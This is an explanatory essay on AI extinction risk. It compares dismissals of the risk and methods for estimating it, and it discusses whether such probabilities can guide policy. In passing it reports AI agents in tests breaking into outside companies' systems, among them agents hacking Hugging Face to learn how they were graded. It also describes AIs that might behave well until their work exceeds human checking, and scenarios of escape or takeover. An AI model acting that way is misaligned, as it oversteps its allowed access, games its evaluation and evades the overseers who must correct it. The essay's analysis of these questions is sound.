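# Refusing to quantify AI extinction risk versus asserting a tiny probability

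## Three ways to dismiss AI extinction risk

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of every human. Some AI researchers give it a probability of 10% or more. Many other people dismiss it, often in similar words, but they may mean that its probability is tiny, that nobody can put a usable probability on it, or that the scenario is science fiction and should not be given a probability at all. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

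All three ways of dismissing the risk appeared in public within a few days of each other in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, and his resignation thread on X accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that they were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can improve itself, and that those who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

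Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Of the chance that AI will kill all humans, he wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," in a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He called the risk from present models low but worried about a future superintelligence, and he conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning one. Another safety researcher at the company, Joe Benton, described Coxon's account as "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) reported that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

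The critics objected to different things. The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, agreed that AI poses serious risks but objected to putting a number on existential risk. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, called any estimate a wild guess in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, but still ranked the danger well below nuclear war. A reader could accept everything Gold wrote and remain as frightened as Hubinger, but would have much less reason to be after accepting LeCun's ranking.

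### What P(doom) stands for

People in the field call an estimate like Hubinger's 10% a P(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, the main discussion site of the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning under uncertainty. It was used mostly by that community and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton, began to warn the public.

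The word "doom" covers several outcomes. Extinction is the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe is broader, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes in it extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. The paper reserves "catastrophic" for disasters on the scale of a tenth of the world's population from which humanity can still recover. By these definitions, an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if civilisation recovered.

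Several statements from September 2026 blur these distinctions. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", words that Newport quotes with alarm in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could possibly be similarly bad. The usual answer is permanent loss of control, which Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, also feared. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, in which case "most people could die". He is describing an existential catastrophe without predicting extinction.

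Estimates also differ in their time frames and conditions. Coxon's "end of the decade" means 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) attached Hubinger's figure to Coxon's date, which makes the estimate a good deal more extreme than the one Hubinger gave. Some people give a probability only on the condition that someone builds superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50% on that condition in October 2026. A person who gave the same 50% but doubted that anyone would build it soon would have a much lower unconditional estimate.

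Published estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99% and Elon Musk around 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. LeCun has said less than 0.01%, and the investor Marc Andreessen zero. Lists of these estimates mix answers to different questions, whereas in expert surveys and forecasting tournaments many people at least answer an identically worded question.

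### Credence and expected value

A P(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event is about as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% chances of rain by collecting a few hundred such forecasts and seeing whether rain followed about a tenth of them, but nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

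People want the number anyway because of what they can do with it. The expected value of a gamble is the sum, over all its outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value. When the outcome is a loss, the same multiplication gives an expected loss. Benthall uses a standard version from risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is vulnerability, which can be read as the share of that value lost if the hazard strikes. For extinction V is 1, since everyone dies, so the formula reduces to the probability of extinction times the value of everyone. That value depends on whom one counts, and Benthall notes that it could include every human life until the sun burns out.

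In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. Gowers says he is unsure how large the risk is, but this calculation requires only the change in probability. By the same method, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of more than 800 million lives, a one-in-a-million chance means about 8,000, and a probability of zero means none. Without a number for H, the expected loss cannot be calculated.

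### The three dismissals

Here is one sentence of each kind, all of them invented:

- Tiny-probability claim: "There's maybe a one-in-a-million chance of AI killing everyone this century."
- Refusal to quantify: "Nobody can put a number on AI killing everyone."
- Science-fiction claim: "AI killing everyone is a film plot."

A person who makes the tiny-probability claim asserts that AI extinction has a probability and that this probability is very small, such as one in a million. Humanity surviving the century would be only weak evidence for that figure. Survival is 99.9999% likely if the figure is right and 90% likely if the risk is 10%, a ratio of about 1.1. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Evidence against the reasons for the claim can show it to be false sooner. Suppose the speaker's figure depends on the belief that engineers will always be able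 to switch an AI system off. Given good evidence that they will not, the speaker would have to raise the figure or find another reason for it.

Someone can claim that the probability of AI extinction is tiny without dismissing the scenario as science fiction. Astronomers think a large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth in a given year, but they still track asteroids. The claim also differs from a refusal to quantify the risk, because it is itself an estimate.

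Someone who refuses to quantify AI extinction risk asserts that no number for it is meaningful, justified or fit for policy. That applies to small numbers as well as large ones, so the refusal doesn't imply that the probability is tiny. Similarly, a doctor who won't give a patient odds before the test results arrive hasn't said the patient is well. The refusal doesn't imply the science-fiction claim either. Gold, for example, wants AI companies' staff to stop publishing such figures, but thinks it reasonable for them to warn people and explain how things could go wrong. A critic refutes the refusal by producing a number that meets the speaker's objection, so what the critic has to show depends on whether the speaker considers such numbers meaningless, unjustified or unfit for policy.

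The science-fiction claim is that the scenario is a fantasy or a category error and doesn't belong among the possibilities people should weigh. Some go further and call it impossible. The title of Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* suggests impossibility, but the text is more careful. "We don't even know if they're possible," the computer scientist writes of superintelligent machines. A critic can refute a claim of impossibility by describing one way the thing could happen, however unlikely, but refuting the charge of fantasy requires connecting the scenario to the real world step by step. Marcus asks for such an account when he complains that nobody on the other side has explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing all of them.

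Does the science-fiction claim entail either of the others? If the speaker means that AI extinction is impossible, then its probability is zero, and this is the one strict entailment among the three. Zero is not just a smaller version of one in a million. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence, a person multiplies the prior odds by a factor that measures the strength of the new evidence. Evidence 100,000 times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not would lift one in a million to about 9%. The same evidence would leave zero at zero. (The entailment does not run backwards. In the mathematics of continuous quantities, a dart has probability zero of hitting any exact point on the board, and it hits one.)

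Dismissing AI extinction risk without claiming that extinction is impossible doesn't imply that its probability is tiny, or even that it has one. A person can call a plague of vampires a fantasy, decline to discuss it, and still put the probability at one in a trillion when pressed. Calling the risk a category error also leaves open whether it has a probability, because philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "the number seven is asleep" is false, and so has a probability of zero, or is meaningless and has no probability.

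### Three strengths of refusal

The strongest way to refuse is to call the number meaningless. On this view, "the probability that AI kills everyone" does not name a quantity, either because events that happen at most once have no probabilities or because nobody has said precisely what the event is. Benthall comes close to the second argument when he objects that "AI" is too vague a term to serve as the hazard in a risk calculation. To answer this refusal, a critic would have to define the event precisely and defend an account of probability that covers single cases. The refusal contradicts the claim that the probability is tiny, because that claim assumes the probability exists.

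More often, critics object that the number is unjustified. Gold grants that figures like Hubinger's are "subjective credences", so he does not think them meaningless, but he argues that no data, model or observation supports them. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic had earlier outbreaks to compare and biological mechanisms that others had tested, whereas nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk similarly complains that the 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Data, a tested model or a relevant forecasting record would answer both critics. On this view, the true risk could be tiny, but nobody can yet justify asserting that it is.

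The mildest reason for refusing to give a number is that it misleads the public. Gold thinks that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment lead will take it for an expert estimate. The computer engineer Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, argues that the public has to trust experts about technology it cannot inspect, and that experts who announce such odds abuse that trust because fear spreads faster than any evidence that follows it. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something without precedent. Passengers who heard the same figure from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. This objection is about how people interpret the number, so a survey could partly test it.

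Anyone who thinks the number is meaningless must also think it is unjustified, because evidence can't support a number that doesn't refer to anything. But someone can think the number is unjustified without thinking it is meaningless, as Gold does. Whether the number misleads the public is a separate question. Listeners might ignore a baseless number, and a researcher with good grounds for an estimate might still keep it out of the newspapers for fear of misleading people.

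Real replies are often harder to classify than the invented sentences. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Ball says Hubinger's figure "seems plucked out of thin air", which is a refusal on the grounds that the number is unjustified. Ball also dismisses "apocalyptic fantasies", which is the science-fiction claim. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), Hamiel calls Coxon's warning "absolutely preposterous", which could express any of the three dismissals. Franzen says he worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill one another, which ranks the two worries without saying how large either is.

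Some of the people reporters consulted did not dismiss the risk. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher at Trail of Bits, told Hall that the recent cases of AI models under test breaking into outside companies' systems had generally been security incidents. He recommended better security practice and would not predict the future.

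## The claim that the probability is tiny

Some sceptics are willing to estimate how likely AI is to kill everyone, and they give a small number. These numbers vary a good deal. A probability of 1% is 10,000 times as high as one in a million.

### The figures

Machine learning researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk at 1% in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes them as calling it "a tail risk worth considering". Byrnes, a much more pessimistic AI safety researcher, treats the 1% as the probability of human extinction in one passage and of a catastrophic AI takeover in another, with no end date. In February 2024, Pope put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1% in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. He also worried that AI could strengthen censorship and halt social progress.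 Many people would call a permanent halt an existential catastrophe, so Pope's probability of existential catastrophe may well be higher than 1%.

Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, tend to go lower. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk, some of them worried experts and others sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics gave about 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The organisers defined that as extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stays below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They had picked these people because they were sceptical, so the figure doesn't describe superforecasters in general. (The median superforecaster in the institute's Existential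 Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the XPT, gave 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100.)

The probability also depends on the period it covers. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. They may think the danger is distant rather than negligible.

Someone can assign a small probability to the risk and still take it seriously. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4% but thinks it justifies major efforts.

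### Why the number might be small

Killing every human is much harder than causing a disaster. Some forecasters in the XPT, whose arguments Hadshar collected, thought that the logistics would be extremely challenging, and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places. A plague that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive. Survivors have rebuilt before, as they did after the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age, and people developed complex civilisations independently several times.

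*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI as one of the four main sources of disagreement in the 2023 study. An AI that regarded people as a threat might search for survivors, which viruses and volcanoes don't do. The difficulty of killing everyone also lowers only the probability of extinction. An AI that took permanent control of the world and ignored a few million people in the mountains would still have caused an existential catastrophe.

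Extinction also has a very low base rate. Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases they use to estimate how likely a new event is. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) considered other things that people have plausibly argued could kill everyone, such as asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and bioterrorism. Estimates of the probability of extinction from these threats ranged from 0 to 0.056%, with a weighted average of 0.0054%, or about 1 in 18,500. Freitas Groff thinks this is a natural benchmark because the case for AI risk rests largely on intuitive arguments, but also argues that it may be misleading because an AI can act on purpose and is therefore likely to do more damage than an accident.

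Some of these base rates are unreliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal extrapolated the trend in death tolls from a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists would wipe out humanity within 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this estimate very seriously, because it would be at least 1,000 times smaller if the trend curved down very slightly.

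The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a more basic objection to arguments from precedent. In *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, he writes that anyone can say there is no evidence for a new danger by drawing the reference class tightly enough. Before the Wright brothers flew, people could point out that every earlier flying machine had failed, and dismiss birds as too different to count. Aaronson would include the cases in which humans displaced less intelligent species and technologically advanced civilisations wiped out less advanced ones. That class has a much higher base rate than asteroids do, although a sceptic can object that the displaced species had no hand in designing humans. The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of reference class, which the data can't settle.

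Sceptics also expect people to respond to warnings. A company that caught its own model plotting against humanity would have a strong reason to put its best engineers on the problem, since its staff would die too if the plot succeeded. Pope and Belrose think those engineers would have good tools, because developers can inspect and adjust every part of an AI's neural network, and can reset it and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. So they expect even superhuman AI to remain easier to control than people. Each generation of controllable AI could then help to control the next, and they see no point at which this has to stop.

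A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of Byrnes' essay accepts this argument if each generation can make sure that the next one really shares human aims. If developers can only prevent harm by monitoring each generation, the argument may fail, because AIs could behave well until they were doing work too difficult for humans to check. Byrnes adds that an easy method of control protects people only if everyone uses it, and that somebody might build a ruthless AI to make money, to win a war or out of curiosity. Byrnes also doubts that the most powerful future systems will resemble today's language models, on which Pope and Belrose based much of their case. Belrose replied that the case holds for a very wide range of systems if developers can adjust their networks directly.

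titotal thinks people often go wrong because they worry that being 99.9% sure of anything about the future of AI is overconfident. Suppose someone who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so gives it a 5% chance. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is some 700 times too high. Ignorance alone is no reason to give an event a probability of at least 1%. The example shows that a tiny probability can be reasonable, but not that it is reasonable for AI extinction, because the Yellowstone estimate comes from geology and nobody has a comparable record for AI.

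Events have weakened some of the premises behind small estimates. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in 2025. Pope said in 2024 that real-world experience had not borne out any of the worst-case scenarios. That remains true, but in 2026 AI models under test broke into outside companies' systems. Although those break-ins were far from an attempt to wipe out humanity, a sceptic can no longer justify a tiny number by claiming that AI can't make plans or get out of a test environment. The difficulty of reaching every remote settlement on Earth is a better premise, because no comparable event has undermined it.

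### Multiplying the conditions

Many sceptics arrive at a tiny number by pointing out that several things would all have to go wrong. The probability that they all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the chain. Here is an invented chain for extinction by 2100:

- Someone builds an AI that can outwit human institutions: 80%.
- Given that, the AI has aims for which it would kill people: 10%.
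- Given all that, it escapes human control: 10%.
- Given all that, it kills everyone and doesn't stop short: 10%.

The product is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0008, or 0.08% (1 in 1,250), even though the sceptic gave every step a probability of at least 10%.

The weak point is the phrase "given all that". Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is far harder to control than the sceptic believes. In this hard case, murderous aims, escape and killing everyone each have a probability of 55%, while in the easy case each has a probability of 5%. Each still averages 10% across the two cases, but the probability of the whole chain is now about 1.7%, some 17 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the hard case. The sceptic who multiplies the averages ignores that an AI turning out to have murderous aims would be evidence for the hard case, and would raise the probability of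 escape from 10% to about 33%.

The statistician Nate Silver seems to have made this mistake in 2015. According to titotal, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies out to 1.6%. Trump won, and titotal thinks the most likely error was overlooking how much success at one stage raised the chance of success at the next. Ignoring the stages altogether would have been a worse error, because long campaigns eliminate most outsiders.

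A chain also describes only one route to extinction. According to a second-hand account, the economist Robin Hanson once estimated a chance of about 1% that a small group's AI would improve itself so quickly that it destroyed the world. His estimate for all AI routes, according to the same account, was between 1% and 50%, because wars, accidents and slower changes could also end badly. Adding routes doesn't always raise the total much. For example, four independent routes at 0.08% each come to about 0.3%.

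Repeated attempts could matter more. If 100 AI systems each had an independent 0.08% chance of killing everyone, the combined chance would be about 7.7%. A sceptic would answer that the attempts are not independent, because people would learn from the failures. This is a fair reply if early failures are visible and leave time to act on them.

### Bates's distribution

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates used survey answers to argue that the risk is probably low. He entered the paper in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. Bates borrowed a chain of six steps from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who had used it to estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and later raised that to about 10%. Bates asked readers of three online forums for their own probabilities, and 42 answered. The catastrophe is one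 in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, gets out of control and permanently disempowers humanity, though it need not kill everyone. The estimates assume that someone invents AGI, and they have no end date.

| Step, given all the steps above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
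| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% |
| AGI gets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%, which is not tiny. But Bates thought multiplying averages hid the disagreement among the respondents, so he had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or more. Low answers have this much influence because a single one makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, five answers of 90% and one of 2% multiply to about 1.2%.

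Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated odds, which gives very low results a lot of weight. The ordinary mean of the same simulations is about 9.6%. If half of 2,000 planets each faced a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other half a 20% risk, about 201 planets would be lost, or 10%. Someone who didn't know which kind of planet they lived on should therefore put their own risk at 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give about 1.6%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for pooling the opinions of equally well-informed people. Bates, however, interprets the simulated results as worlds that people might be living in, so the ordinary mean gives the probability.

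So the risk can be more likely than not to be below 3%, even though a person who accepts the whole distribution should have a credence of nearly 10%. Bates concludes that funders should try to find out which kind of world this is, which seems right whichever mean they prefer.

Picking the answers from different respondents also assumes the steps are independent, which Bates acknowledges as a weakness. Keeping each respondent's six answers together raises the ordinary mean to about 17%. The calculation also drops the branch in which someone deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task, because the AI would not be out of control. The average respondent gave that a 37.5% chance. The chain doesn't allow for more than one AGI either, and Bates says it would badly misdescribe the risk if containing one such system did not mean containing the next.

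### What a small number commits its holder to

Anyone who gives a number has to change it when the evidence changes, and a chain of conditions shows by how much. If experiments showed that no available method could contain a dangerous AI, the sceptic with the invented chain would have to raise the 10% for escape to nearly 100%, and the total from 0.08% to almost 0.8%. Someone who has only called the risk "negligible" can keep using that word after the same experiments without admitting that their estimate has changed.

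A number also lets readers compare AI extinction with other risks, which doesn't always help the sceptic's case. Pope and Belrose's 1% is about 185 times the average that Freitas Groff found for other extinction threats. Even one in a million is high compared with some risks. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, or roughly 7 in 100 million between now and 2100. A person who gives AI extinction one in a million over the same period therefore considers it more than ten times as likely as the impact.

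Finally, someone who states a probability can be wrong by a measurable amount. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If AI killed everyone, the penalty would be 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and 13.8 for one in a million. If it didn't, both penalties would be close to zero. Nobody would be left to score forecasts after extinction, but forecasts of the steps leading to it can be scored earlier. If one of those steps happened, a sceptic who had given it 10% would receive a penalty of 2.3, compared with 0.7 for someone who had given it 50%.

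### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small numbers face a difficulty that 1% mostly escapes. An expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster has shown how likely the disaster is if the calculation is sound. Ord and his co-authors, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, point out that the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be far greater than one in a billion. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

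P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second the case in which it is flawed. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand probability. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

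Suppose that a sceptic's argument gives AI extinction a probability of one in a million, that the argument is 95% likely to be sound, and that the risk is 1% if it is not:

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

The total is about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the argument's own figure of one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument fails. Calculating the sceptic's figure more precisely, or lowering it to one in a trillion, would hardly change the total.

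A 95% chance that an argument is sound allows for only small doubts about each part of it. Ord and colleagues divide soundness into the adequacy of the background theory, the adequacy of the model built on that theory, and the correctness of the calculations. Probabilities of 98%, 97% and 99.9% for these multiply to about 95%. In physics the theory may deserve more than 98%, but nobody has a tested theory of how a superintelligent AI would behave. Even careful experts make mistakes. The paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

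Ord and colleagues wrote about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) draws on their work and recalls a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, even a very good one. A calculation may correctly produce such a figure, but a person can't hold it as their credence unless they think the chance that they made a mistake is just as small, or that a mistake would make no difference.

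Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a middling estimate, but it raises an estimate of one in a million because almost any other figure is higher. It lowers extremely high estimates for the same reason. If an argument for a 99.99% chance of doom is 95% likely to be sound, and the risk is 1% otherwise, the overall probability falls to about 95%. The correction matters much less for a sceptic like Pope. If an argument for a 1% risk is 95% likely to be sound, and the risk is 10% otherwise, the overall probability is about 1.5%.

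The sceptic's better reply is that the 1% in the worked example is itself a guess, and the total depends on it. If the risk were only one in 10,000 when the argument failed, the total would be about 6 in a million. If it were 10%, the total would be 0.5%. A person who already distrusted estimates of AI risk has no reason to trust this one. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have accurate values for these inputs, but say that crude ones are enough to change how people see certain calculations. The formula can't establish that the risk of AI extinction is 0.05%. But anyone who asserts one in a million must also believe that the risk would still be tiny if their main argument failed, and they need some reason for believing it.

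A second argument could supply that reason. If two independent arguments each imply a risk of one in a million and each is 95% likely to be sound, both fail only 0.25% of the time. If the risk is 1% when both fail, the total risk drops from about 500 in a million with one argument to about 26 in a million with two. The arguments must be independent, though. A sceptic who argues that engineers could switch off a dangerous AI, and that governments would order them to, has given two reasons that both fail if the switch doesn't work.

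## The claim that no probability is fit to guide policy

Some critics object to any probability of AI extinction, whether one in a million or 10%, at least as a basis for government policy. The fullest case for this view is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor wrote in 2024 for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They looked for a justification for the existential risk estimates cited in policy debates and concluded that none of the estimates had one.

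### Why governments have to explain their numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials who restrict something because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to the public, and that they can only get the explanation from whoever made the forecast. They base this on the principle that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people because of a disputed belief that those people could reasonably reject. A bookmaker doesn't have to explain the odds on a horse race, because anyone who distrusts them can decline to bet, but people can't opt out of a government ban.

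The explanation behind a risk estimate matters more when a policy is expensive, and more still when a few people bear most of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up to prevent a disaster that they may consider imaginary. If they asked why, "a forecaster thinks the risk is 10%" would not be an adequate answer, and a higher number would be no better. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for evidence.

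Narayanan and Kapoor require stronger justification for more drastic policies, and accept a weaker one for measures such as preparing for economic disruption. Taken literally, the principle would stop governments from doing much. Central banks, for example, raise interest rates based on forecasts that competent economists dispute, and some people lose their jobs as a result. But a central bank can publish its model and its past errors, which nobody can do for extinction.

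### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster who wants to persuade a sceptic can point to similar cases in the past, deduce the probability from a model that both of them trust, or ask the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call these inductive, deductive and subjective estimates, and think all three fail for AI extinction risk.

Car insurers estimate risk from how often similar drivers in the same city have crashed. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for setting a premium. Political events are harder to estimate this way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years and helped to organise the XPT, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change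 of currency. Each of these reference classes could have a different base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has one correct reference class, and that the choice always involves some intuition. They think AI extinction is much further from anything in the record than a Greek exit was.

People have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. The essay replies that the main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, and that none of these cases bears on either. This is a better objection than the complaint that AI has never killed everyone, because it identifies the evidence that would help. Some of that evidence has since appeared. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts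 how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet during a test and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Such incidents are weak evidence about superintelligence, but forecasters now have more evidence than in 2024 about how often developers lose control of their systems.

A forecaster with a good enough model doesn't need past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching the suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can calculate this because he has worked out that the suspect is methodically searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and nothing else about the suspect's behaviour is uncertain.

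Real forecasters seldom have such a simple model, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider asteroids an exception. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. They then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk is the frequency of impacts above that threshold. This works because the system is purely physical, whereas the danger from AI depends on future inventions and how people govern them.

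The nearest equivalent for AI starts from the number of computations a human brain performs and assumes that AGI would need about as many. According to the essay, these assumptions are much shakier than the astronomers'. Even if they were right, they would only help estimate when AGI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it. A chain of conditions, such as the one Bates borrowed from Carlsmith, looks more like a model of the whole risk, but each step still needs a probability, and so far those have come from judgement.

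Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster who relies on judgement alone is only skipping the explanation. They argue that an intuition is a guess unless it draws on past cases or some theory, even if the forecaster can't say which. They cite the XPT to show how far apart the guesses are. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 still ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and the lowest quarter gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the tournament's graph.

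Narayanan and Kapoor were also unimpressed by the forecasters' written reasons. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they say anyone could do it.

Disagreement on this scale doesn't prove that everyone is guessing, since some forecasters could have had better evidence or judgement than others. But a government would need to know which ones, and the essay argues that it couldn't tell from their past scores, because overestimating very rare events hardly affects a forecaster's score.

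Narayanan and Kapoor have one more reason to call the AI estimates guesses, because the models behind them may be wrong. Ord and his co-authors recommend adding the risk that would remain if the main argument failed. Nobody can use a model to calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who follows this advice has to guess part of the answer. But the same is true of asteroid estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They would have to say that the guess matters less for asteroids because so much of the model has been tested against observations. This is a sensible reply, but it makes the difference between asteroids and AI one of degree.

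### What the essay doesn't claim

Liron Shapira devoted an episode of Doom Debates, his podcast about AI extinction, to the essay within days. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) attributes the essay's argument to a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that beliefs come in degrees and should follow the rules of probability. On that theory, a person can assign a probability to anything, including an event that can happen only once.

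Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They recommend a defence of such probabilities by the blogger Scott Alexander and say that their own objection is empirical. They consider present estimates of existential risk unreliable and unjustified, which could change in theory, though they don't expect it to. Bayesian epistemology doesn't settle the political question, because a forecaster's credences can obey every rule of probability and still give other people no reason to accept a law based on them.

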